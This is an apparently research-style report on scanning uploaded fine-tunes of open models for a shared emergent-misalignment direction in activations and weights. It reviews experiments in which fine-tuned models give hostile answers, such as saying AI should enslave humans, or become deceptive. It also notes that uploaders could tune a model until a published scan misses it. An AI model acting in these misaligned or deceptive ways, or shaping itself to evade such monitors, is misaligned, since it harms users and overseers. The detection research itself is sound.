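# Scanning uploaded fine-tunes for a shared misalignment direction in weights and activations

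## Derivatives, emergent misalignment and directions inside a model

Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba release language models as files that anyone can download. People often change these models and share the results, mostly through hubs, which are sites where users upload and download models. Hugging Face is the main one. In 2025 researchers found that one such change, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples such as insecure code, can make it give hostile or reckless answers on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. Later studies reported that models misaligned in this way tend to shift along a similar direction in their internal activity. A hub, or a company about to use a downloaded model, could therefore test for misalignment by measuring this shift, which would take less compute than collecting and grading the model's answers. Nearly everything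 known about such a test comes from models that researchers misaligned on purpose.

### How people change a released model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, most of them arranged in matrices. In this report, a "base model" is the released model someone starts from, even if its developer has already trained it to chat and to refuse harmful requests. (Elsewhere the term often means a model before that training.) A derivative is any model someone makes from a base model.

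The commonest way to make one is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the derivative is as large as its base. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a lighter method that freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA$$

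If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than both $d$ and $k$. (A constant also scales the product, but it matters little here.) For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 26 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains about 82,000. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The maker of this small file, called a LoRA adapter, can share it alone or add $BA$ to the base and share a full-size model, which looks from the outside like a fully fine-tuned one.

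Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, say 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on a laptop, but it introduces a small rounding error in nearly every weight. These operations can follow one another, as when one person fine-tunes a model, another merges the result with a different model, and a third quantizes the merge.

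A hub usually receives a fine-tune's weights but not its training data, because the training happened on someone else's machine. For most uploads, the hub therefore cannot inspect the dataset, which would be the obvious way to catch a harmful fine-tune. A Hugging Face model card has fields for the base model and training datasets, but the uploader fills these in, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, and many uploaders add little. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 releases and found that 70.72% did not state their variant type. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

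### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues discovered emergent misalignment more or less by accident. They first reported it in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned several models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 ordinary coding requests (like "Write a function that copies a file"), each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

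The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as trained, over 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, which it had not been trained to do. It said that AI should enslave humans when the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, and it suggested taking expired medication when they asked what to do about boredom. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the same questions 0% of the time.

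To test whether insecure code itself causes broad misalignment, Betley and colleagues ran a control in which the same vulnerable code appeared as material for a security course. The code was nearly identical, but the apparent intent of whoever was writing it differed, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The result is less clear on smaller models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated both fine-tunes on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and got misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version. If anything, the educational version produced more misalignment. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training, but it was small and did not appear in the model's graded answers.

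All these percentages depend on a scoring rule. A second language model, the judge, gives each answer two marks from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment mark is below 30 and its coherence mark is at least 50. For example, a clearly written recommendation of fraud with an alignment mark of 10 and a coherence mark of 95 counts as misaligned. Sinister gibberish marked 10 and 20 does not count because it is too incoherent, and a dubious answer marked 45 and 95 does not count because its alignment mark is too high. The rule includes a coherence minimum because fine-tuning can also break a model, and broken text tends to get low marks on both scales.

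By this rule, the insecure-code GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on 8 selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is probably a better guide to what outsiders would see if they didn't know which questions to ask, though newspapers repeat the 20% figure. At a 6% rate, a tester who samples ten answers will see no misaligned answers more than half the time, assuming the answers are independent ($0.94^{10} \approx 0.54$).

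Rates from different papers are hard to compare. A 7% rate in one set-up and a 6% rate in another do not show which model is worse, because the questions and grading can differ. Nadaf used a Qwen model as judge and found that its alignment scores took only about ten distinct values, so a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used 44 questions and a stricter grader that looks for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

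Insecure code is also a rather weak way to produce the effect. Wang and colleagues got more misalignment from wrong advice on health, law, car repair and other subjects. A group at Imperial College London used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and got misalignment rates of about 40%, compared with 5.9% for insecure code, along with more coherent answers. Researchers now routinely study models made this way, which they call organisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three of them on 168 questions with eight answers each, and reports misalignment rates of 26.8% (medical), 34.5% (finance) and 27.3% (sports). The base model matters too. El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos y esclavizar* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code, whereas the newer GPT-4.1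 had a rate of 50%. Even the strong organisms give unobjectionable or merely mediocre answers most of the time, which is a large part of why researchers want to look inside them.

### The residual stream, directions and projections

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as a learned list of numbers for the token, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. With some details left out, the layer computes

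$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, processes each token's vector separately. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 48 layers, and each vector has 5,120 entries. The values of these vectors on a particular input are the model's activations.

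Researchers often find that some property of the text, or of the model's behaviour, corresponds to a direction in this space. The simplest way to find one is to subtract two averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did so for refusal. They ran a chat model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at a fixed layer and token position, and took

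$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

The length of $r$ measures how far apart the two averages are. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$, which is the direction itself. A misalignment direction comes from the same subtraction with different groups, either misaligned and aligned answers or the activations of an organism and those of its base model.

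The projection of an activation $x$ onto the direction measures how far $x$ lies along it, and is the dot product $\hat{r} \cdot x = \sum_j \hat{r}_j x_j$. For an example with two entries instead of 5,120, let $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and suppose the base model's average activation is $(1, 1)$, which projects to 1.4. A derivative with an average of $(2, 3)$ projects to 3.6, so it has moved by 2.2 along the direction. Another derivative, with an average of $(1.8, 0.4)$, has moved a distance of exactly 1 from the base model, but its projection is still 1.4 because it moved at a right angle to $\hat{r}$ and a projection measures only change along $\hat{r}$.

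*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) derives its directions from the model before fine-tuning, using system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) that embody a trait such as harmlessness and others that contradict it, with 150 activations on each side. It then runs 115 neutral prompts through the fine-tuned model, averages the residual stream activations at the last token of each prompt, and projects the average onto those directions. The model doesn't have to write any answers, so none need to be judged. The paper monitors a model during training, but the same calculation would work on a finished upload. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is explicitly aimed at screening fine-tuned models before deployment, as a less resource-intensive alternative to probing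 their behaviour.

This kind of test is called an activation scan. A weight scan examines $\Delta W$, the difference between the derivative's weight matrices and the base model's, without running the model. Both scans are of interest because of the claim that a direction found in a few organisms will also appear in derivatives that other people trained on different data.

A weakness of subtracting averages is that the result contains everything that differs between the two groups, and misaligned answers may also be blunter, shorter or more casual than aligned ones. Nadaf guards against this by having the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes a careful one. Because the response is identical both times, its content cannot account for the difference.

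### Uncensored models

Many people remove a model's refusals on purpose. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and defines uncensoring as using techniques that target the refusal behaviour in the weights. Some of the demand is plainly malicious, and much of it is for role-play, fiction or security work. Unlike the broadly misaligned organisms above, which give harmful responses to harmless requests, an uncensored model does what the user asks, even when the request is harmful.

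Broad misalignment can occur without a loss of refusals, and vice versa. When Betley and colleagues asked their insecure-code model for a napalm recipe, it refused. Yet on innocuous questions such as "What is your wish?", the insecure-code models gave malicious answers far more often than jailbroken models, meaning here models fine-tuned not to refuse. Wang and colleagues tested the reverse case, a "helpful-only" GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It scored 7% on their misalignment measure, but its bad answers were confined to a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it broadly misaligned, about as much as it did the ordinary GPT-4o. Telling the two conditions apart therefore requires checking which questions draw the bad answers, because an overall rate can hide the difference.

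Uncensoring and misalignment are only partly separate inside a model. Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models, though there are probably several. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds distinct directions for different kinds. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for refusing from a direction for recognising a request as harmful. These results give some hope that a scan could ignore uncensoring and respond only to misalignment. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that training on misaligned data strengthens internal features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakens those for refusal, crisis response and empathetic language. An uncensored role-play model might show some of the same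 changes. If it does, a scan tested only on organisms and well-behaved derivatives will look more accurate than it is, because the test leaves out the thousands of models on a hub that fall between the two.

### Who would scan, and whom they would catch

A hub would scan every model at upload, with very little computation available for each and little knowledge of what any of them is for. A deployer, meaning a company or person who puts a downloaded model into use, has only one model to check and can use more computation on it. The deployer can scan the model beforehand and keep projecting activations while it answers real users, which a hub that only stores the file cannot do.

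Some uploaders don't know that anything is wrong with their model. They may have trained it on a poor dataset that looked harmless. Wang and colleagues found that subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice. Other uploaders may not have trained the model at all. 10a Labs found that the accounts that produce uncensored models and the accounts that repackage them in compressed form overlap by only 24%, so the uploader of a quantized copy often had no part in making the original. The number of broadly misaligned models that reach hubs by accident is unknown. Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that such accidents may be rarer than the laboratory results imply. When they fine-tuned on natural, human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the starting model was already slightly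 misaligned.

Other uploaders know that their model is misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models specifically to carry out harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. An uploader who wants to get a misaligned model past a hub's scan can download the same base model, run any published scan and keep adjusting the derivative until its score looks normal. The makers of standard model organisms had no reason to do this, so detection rates measured on their models are evidence only about uploaders who don't know their model is misaligned. Separate experiments are needed to measure how well a scan detects models that were adjusted to evade it.

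## Whether separately fine-tuned models share one direction

A scanner can measure movement only along directions it already has, so it will catch a misaligned upload only if the upload has moved in roughly the same direction as organisms that someone studied earlier. Anna Soligo and colleagues published the first evidence that this happens in June 2025, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They computed a misalignment direction for each of several organisms trained on different harmful data, and compared the directions by cosine similarity:

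$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Nadaf, whose paper includes a close review of this work, reports that the cosines between organisms were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

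Soligo and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour, by removing it from the activations while the model ran:

$$x' = x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

In the earlier example, removing $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$ from an activation of $(2,3)$ leaves $(-0.16,\,0.12)$, whose projection onto $\hat r$ is zero. Nadaf reports that removing a direction computed at layer 24 from every layer reduced one model organism's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at layer 24 alone reduced it to 4%. Removing the same direction also eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in organisms trained on other data with other adapter set-ups.

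The cosines matter more to a scanner than the removal experiment. Removal shows that the direction contributes to bad answers, but a scan requires misaligned and safe derivatives to sit at different places along the direction. Even a direction with no influence on behaviour could meet that condition.

Later papers differ somewhat on which two groups Soligo and colleagues contrasted to get the direction. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which follows their method, contrasts a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers with its aligned ones, while Nadaf describes a contrast between an organism and the model it started from. A scan compares an upload with its base, so it needs a direction from a contrast between models. If the directions came from contrasts between answers, the cosines may be high partly because misaligned answers resemble one another.

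### A common starting point

Nadaf points out that all of these model organisms were low-rank fine-tunes of one released checkpoint. The result therefore shows that different fine-tunes of the same checkpoint share a misalignment direction, which is a narrower finding than a direction shared by language models in general.

There are good reasons to expect fine-tunes of the same base model to share a direction. A LoRA fine-tune begins as an exact copy of its base, because the matrix $B$ starts at zero, and a short training run at low rank usually keeps it close to the base. Each entry of the residual stream then represents nearly the same thing in every fine-tune. If the base model already represents reckless speakers along some direction, several reckless datasets can all shift the fine-tuned models along it. Two models that different companies trained from scratch have no such correspondence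 between their entries, and may have different numbers of them.

This limit matters less for a hub than for theory, because a hub would normally compare each upload with its own base model. But the hub would need reference organisms for every base model, unless it could translate directions between base models, which is a separate question.

The shared starting point may also be earlier than the released checkpoint. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a direction from one Qwen2.5 checkpoint and injected it into another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that later training does not completely rearrange whatever the direction represents.

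### A persona subspace in the untouched model

If something already present in the base model causes the agreement, it should be detectable before any harmful training. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the same-response contrast between a reckless and a careful speaker. Each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) had 12 questions, and the differences at 24 layers gave 288 vectors per domain. For each domain, Nadaf kept the top four singular vectors, which are the directions that best summarise the set. They span a four-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

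To measure how far two domains agree, write the four directions for domain $i$ as the columns of a matrix $U_i$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The overlap is

$$\frac{1}{4}\,\big\|U_i^{\top}U_j\big\|_F^2$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random subspaces would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The six pairs of domains averaged 0.513, which is 657 times as much, and ranged from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports.

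The multiple of 657 is so large mainly because random subspaces barely overlap in so many dimensions. An overlap of 0.513 corresponds to angles of about 45 degrees, so the domains share roughly half of their persona subspaces. Nadaf ran the same procedure with contrasts of writing style, such as formal against casual, and got a higher overlap of 0.801. Style would score high anyway because formal writing looks much the same in medicine as in code, so this result doesn't make the persona subspace a matter of style. When Nadaf compared the two directly, about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. The remaining 18% is well above chance, so a scanner will probably register some harmless changes of tone as movement towards misalignment.

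Nadaf then tested the subspace causally. In one experiment the model trained on bad advice while the researcher removed the subspace from its activations at three layers, on every pass:

$$x' = x-UU^{\top}x$$

After ordinary training on this data, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the subspace reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size gave 27.5%. But with the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Its adherence to the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although this measure comes from the same alignment scores and so isn't independent evidence. The intervention may have prevented misalignment by leaving the model unable to portray any kind of bad adviser.

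In the converse experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the base model's activations at increasing strengths, without any fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%. At least 98% of responses were still coherent at these strengths, and adding a random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. The base model evidently has the capacity for broad misalignment before fine-tuning.

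A scanner examines only finished models, so a less prominent result from the same paper is more relevant. Removing the subspace from an organism that had already finished training eliminated only 36% of its misalignment (interval 17% to 52%). In Soligo and colleagues' main test, removing a direction taken from a misaligned model eliminated nearly all of the misalignment. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison (Nadaf intervened at three layers, for instance). Still, they suggest that reference directions should come from actual organisms, because prompts that describe a reckless speaker capture only part of what fine-tuning changes.

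### Shifts and attention heads in common

Nadaf also compared three published organisms made from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. The comparison used the shift in each organism's activations away from the base model, which is close to what a scan would measure. After Nadaf removed one direction common to all three, the remaining shifts agreed at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and between 0.84 and 0.94 at individual layers. Random adapters of matching size scored 0.11 after the same steps.

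Random adapters are a weak comparison for a hub, because nobody uploads them. The hub would need to know how far harmless fine-tunes move in the same direction, and another of Nadaf's measurements raises the concern that they move almost as far as harmful ones. Training on a mixture of bad advice from four domains raised the log-probability that a model assigns to a fixed set of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm). A harmless mixture of the same size and variety raised it by 115.2, so only about a tenth of the increase was specific to the bad data. Yet the models behaved very differently, giving misaligned answers 26.9% of the time after the bad mixture and 1.0% after the harmless one. Activations may separate the two kinds of model better than log-probabilities do, but a test against random adapters can't establish that.

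*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* compares individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which work separately and each add their output to the residual stream. The study made three organisms from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same three kinds of advice. For each organism, it copied the output of one head at a time into the base model and measured how much this turned the base model's activations at layer 23 towards the organism's misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads tested, three were among the five with the largest effect for all three organisms.

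The researchers then replaced the outputs of each organism's top five heads with what those heads would have produced in the base model, and had the organism generate answers. As a control, they did the same with ten sets of random heads from the same layers.

| Organism | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads restored to base | Random heads restored to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
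| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When the researchers replaced one organism's outputs at these heads with another's, the replacement outputs reproduced 59% to 119% of the original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than similar directions alone, but it comes from nine prompts and from organisms made by one recipe from one small model. The researchers also computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of responses, written by the medical organism. Three slightly different versions of one model will represent identical text similarly whether or not they are misaligned, so part of the overlap in heads may come from the shared text.

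### Looking for the direction in the weights

Nadaf's experiments suggest that a weight scan would not work if it only checked how much of the weight change $\Delta W$ points along the misalignment direction $\hat r$. That simple check would work if fine-tuning wrote the direction straight into the weights.

In a variant of the training experiment, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights, instead of from the activations. This prevented the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along the subspace. The model still became just as misaligned, at 26.6% against 26.7% without the restriction. The comparison with the activation experiment is slightly unequal, because this run trained only two kinds of matrix and the other trained seven.

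Nadaf then tried to edit misalignment out of finished models, in three ways:

- An attempt to remove the general disposition while keeping the ability to portray a bad character reduced the ability at least as much as the disposition.
- Subtracting the persona component from an organism's weight change had no useful effect. The component made up 0.3% of the change, measured by squared size, and deleting it made about as much difference as deleting a random piece of the same size.
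- Clearing the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream left the model as easy to push back into misalignment as before. About 97% of the direction reappeared within the cleared subspace when Nadaf extracted it again.

This is likely because a change in one layer's weights passes through all the later layers before it affects the answer. A layer can add a vector that looks unrelated to misalignment, and later layers can turn it into movement along the misalignment direction. Soligo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained a rank-one adapter, which can add only multiples of a single vector to the residual stream, and according to Nadaf that vector had a cosine of 0.04 with their misalignment direction. The adapter's effects aligned more closely with the direction in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40.

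None of this rules out a common pattern in the weights. Nadaf built a second, eight-dimensional subspace from the organisms' own weight changes, and found that a fine-tune's update concentrates there about a hundred times more than expected by chance. A weight scan could use a reference built this way. But Nadaf didn't build an equivalent subspace from harmless fine-tunes, so fine-tuning this model on anything may produce the same concentration. The three failed edits are also less independent than they look, because they all translated the activation subspace into weights in the same crude way.

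### Data and training methods that break the agreement

The medical, financial and sports datasets behind most of these results are fairly similar, since each pairs a person's question with prose advice that would harm them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares datasets by their distance from one another and by how evil their content is. It places these three close together, with insecure code and other code-formatted data much farther away. The paper also extracts new directions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct models trained on data from outside this cluster. Removing a medical organism's own direction reduced its misalignment, as expected, but removing the direction of an insecure-code organism made from the same base significantly increased the medical organism's misalignment.

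This result is the most damaging for a scan with a single direction, because the two organisms shared a starting point and their results still disagreed. The medical organism may have moved the opposite way along the insecure-code direction. If so, a scan based only on insecure code would rate it as safer than its base. Nadaf's persona subspaces don't contradict this, even though 89% of the code subspace lay within the part that all four domains share, because Nadaf obtained them by telling the model that a writer on code was reckless. A model can represent reckless programmers and reckless doctors in similar ways without insecure-code training moving it towards either.

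*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports similar disagreement. Its models became misaligned in a different way, after training on aligned data, and the cosines between their directions were below the 0.8 that Soligo and colleagues found. The paper concludes that no single "evilness" vector underlies them. Misalignment from aligned data would be a particular problem for a hub, because uploaders who trained on such data have little reason to suspect that their models are misaligned.

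The fine-tuning method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code twice, once with LoRA and once by updating every weight. They then compared each model's drift (the change in its average activations) with a misalignment direction, which amounts to an activation scan. The LoRA model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the cosine between its drift and the direction was +0.17 at rank 1. The fully fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, and its cosine was −0.10.

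The score had the right sign in both cases, since the model that moved away from the direction was the one that stayed aligned. But the cosine was only 0.17, so about 3% of the drift, in squared length, lay along the misalignment direction ($0.17^2\approx 0.03$). Drake and Eberstadt also found a much larger movement back towards the model's state before alignment training. This movement was nearly at right angles to the misalignment direction and was not specific to misaligned models. A scan that measured only how far a derivative had moved would mostly pick up this general drift.

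Full fine-tuning does produce broad misalignment when the data is more openly harmful. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned on bad medical advice, about 21% of answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction lowered this to 10%, so something else accounted for about half of the misaligned answers. They describe the persona as partly shared between model organisms, not as a single universal axis.

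*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. The researchers repeatedly misaligned and realigned a model. A few aligned examples seemed to make it resistant to further misalignment, but the resistance disappeared once they matched the lengths of the aligned and misaligned answers. Nadaf fairly replies that their evidence on signatures concerns how an adapter changes between training checkpoints, which has little bearing on the activations of a finished model. The concern about length is harder to dismiss, because a reference direction built from unusually short misaligned answers would lead a hub to flag models that simply give short answers.

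### Whether misalignment is one kind of behaviour

A shared direction would also be of limited use if "misalignment" covered several unrelated problems. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this by looking at behaviour alone. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, which gave 104 derivatives, and scored each on eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a base model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ and its derivative at rate $r'$, the shift is

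$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase. Derivatives trained on the harmful datasets had an average shift of 0.233. For matched derivatives trained on harmless answers it was −0.023.

The eight behaviours mostly rose and fell together. In a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of behaviours that vary most, the first component accounted for 77.5% of the variation. The effective number of dimensions, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, was 1.63, where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along component $i$. It would be 1 if all the behaviours varied exactly together and 8 if they were unrelated and varied equally. Deception dominated the second component and weapons the third.

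This supports a scan with one direction less than it seems to, because each dataset's average profile was subtracted before the analysis. The remaining variation was mostly between base models, so the dominant component shows that a base model prone to one bad behaviour tends to be prone to the others. For a hub scanning many derivatives of the same base, the differences between datasets matter, and the subtraction removed them.

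Other comparisons in the study show those differences. Among 1,317 pairs of derivatives with the same misalignment rate on the eight questions most researchers use, the median gap on the behaviour where the two differed most was 0.28, compared with 0.07 between repeated measurements of one derivative. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Fine-tuning on one set of misaligned mathematics answers also gave a rate of 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception.

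Answers to the standard questions predicted deception less well than any other behaviour. Deception also shifted the most in nine of the thirteen datasets, although judges and human graders agreed on it less than on most behaviours. Researchers usually use answers to these questions to choose organisms, and often to compute their directions, so a scan built this way might miss a derivative that has mainly become deceptive. Domingues and colleagues did not examine activations, and it remains open whether such a derivative still moves along the usual direction.

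### What a scanner can assume

The evidence supports one fairly specific assumption, that fine-tuning a base model with LoRA on openly harmful advice will probably move it in much the same direction as the hub's own LoRA organisms of that base. A direction derived from insecure code can fail on medical organisms, so the hub would do better to keep several directions from different kinds of data and check each upload against all of them. It would also have to set its thresholds using harmless derivatives of the same base, including fully fine-tuned ones.

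The choice of prompts seems to be less of a problem. A scan would fail if the shift appeared only on the training topic, which a hub's operators usually don't know. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found moderate-to-high overlap between a model's activation shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. In the attention-head study, all three organisms had moved towards their misalignment directions on all ten validation prompts before writing any answer, though the average increase in cosine was only 0.07 to 0.09.

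Some base models may not yield reference organisms. The thirteen datasets that gave Ministral-3-14B an average shift of 0.565 gave Qwen3.8-27B a shift of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their adapters had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because they changed the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers and left a different mechanism in the other 48 unchanged. If so, the model could still be vulnerable to someone who updates all of its weights, and a hub that makes its organisms with the standard LoRA recipe would have no direction for detecting the resulting fine-tune.

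## Checking activations against a known direction

In its simplest form, an activation scan has six steps:

1. Choose a layer of the base model and a reference direction $\hat r$ of length 1 at that layer, for example one computed from organisms of the same base.
2. Run $N$ fixed, neutral prompts through the base model and record the residual stream at that layer for the last token of each prompt.
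3. Run the same prompts, in the same chat format, through the derivative and record the same vectors.
4. Average each set and subtract the base's average from the derivative's. The result is the shift.
5. Project the shift onto $\hat r$.
6. Flag the derivative if the projection exceeds a threshold.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to one formula, in which $p_i$ is the $i$-th prompt:

$$s=\hat r\cdot\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_{\text{derivative}}(p_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_{\text{base}}(p_i)\right)$$

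The last token is a natural place to measure because its vector can contain information from the whole prompt, and the model uses that vector to compute the first word of its answer. A scanner needs to compute the base model's average only once and can reuse it for every derivative of that base.

Suppose $\hat r=(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$, and one derivative has shifted by $(1,0,3)$ and another by $(3,1,0)$. Both have moved the same distance, $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$, but the first shift projects to $0.6+2.4=3.0$ and the second to 1.8, so a threshold of 2.5 flags only the first. If the second derivative had moved twice as far in the same direction, to $(6,2,0)$, it would score 3.6 and the scan would flag it too, even though most of its movement is orthogonal to $\hat r$. The scan could flag a long, harmless fine-tune for this reason.

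The geometry doesn't determine the threshold, so someone has to calibrate it using derivative models whose behaviour they have already measured. Most of the scan's practical difficulties come from this calibration.

### The trait-space study

Huy Nghiem and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested a more elaborate version of this scan in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They replaced the single direction with seven, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They found all seven by prompting the base model, so they didn't need a model organism. The 115 measurement prompts covered technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, plus 15 that put pressure on the model to agree with the user.

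The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The size of a typical activation varied about eightyfold among them, so the researchers divided each shift by the size of the base model's average activation. For each model, they chose the layer where adding the directions changed the model's answers most without making them incoherent.

The researchers used a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict each derivative's rate of misaligned answers from its seven numbers. The scan flags any derivative with a predicted rate above 6%. To calibrate the forest, they fine-tuned each base model 12 times with LoRA, three times each on insecure code, jailbreak data, bad medical advice and school mathematics. They saved 13 checkpoints (snapshots of the model during training) from each run and graded 72 answers from every checkpoint, so each base model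 needs more than 11,000 graded answers before its derivatives can be scanned.

The researchers used three other datasets for the test: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. These gave 36 training runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 had a true misalignment rate above 6%. The scan missed four of the 217 (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the other 251 (2.0%). When the researchers had a different model regrade the answers, the same finished models out of the 36 were above 6%.

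These figures are very good, but a hub shouldn't expect to match them. Checkpoints from one run resemble one another, so the test provides much less evidence than 468 separate models would. The confidence intervals allow for this, and run from 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and from 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms. The 251 safe examples are a bigger concern. Of these, 156 came from the number-sequence runs, which hardly changed the models, and the other 95 were early checkpoints from runs that later became dangerous. The test therefore included no finished model that had learned a lot from harmless data, although most uploads to a hub are presumably models of this kind.

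### One direction or seven

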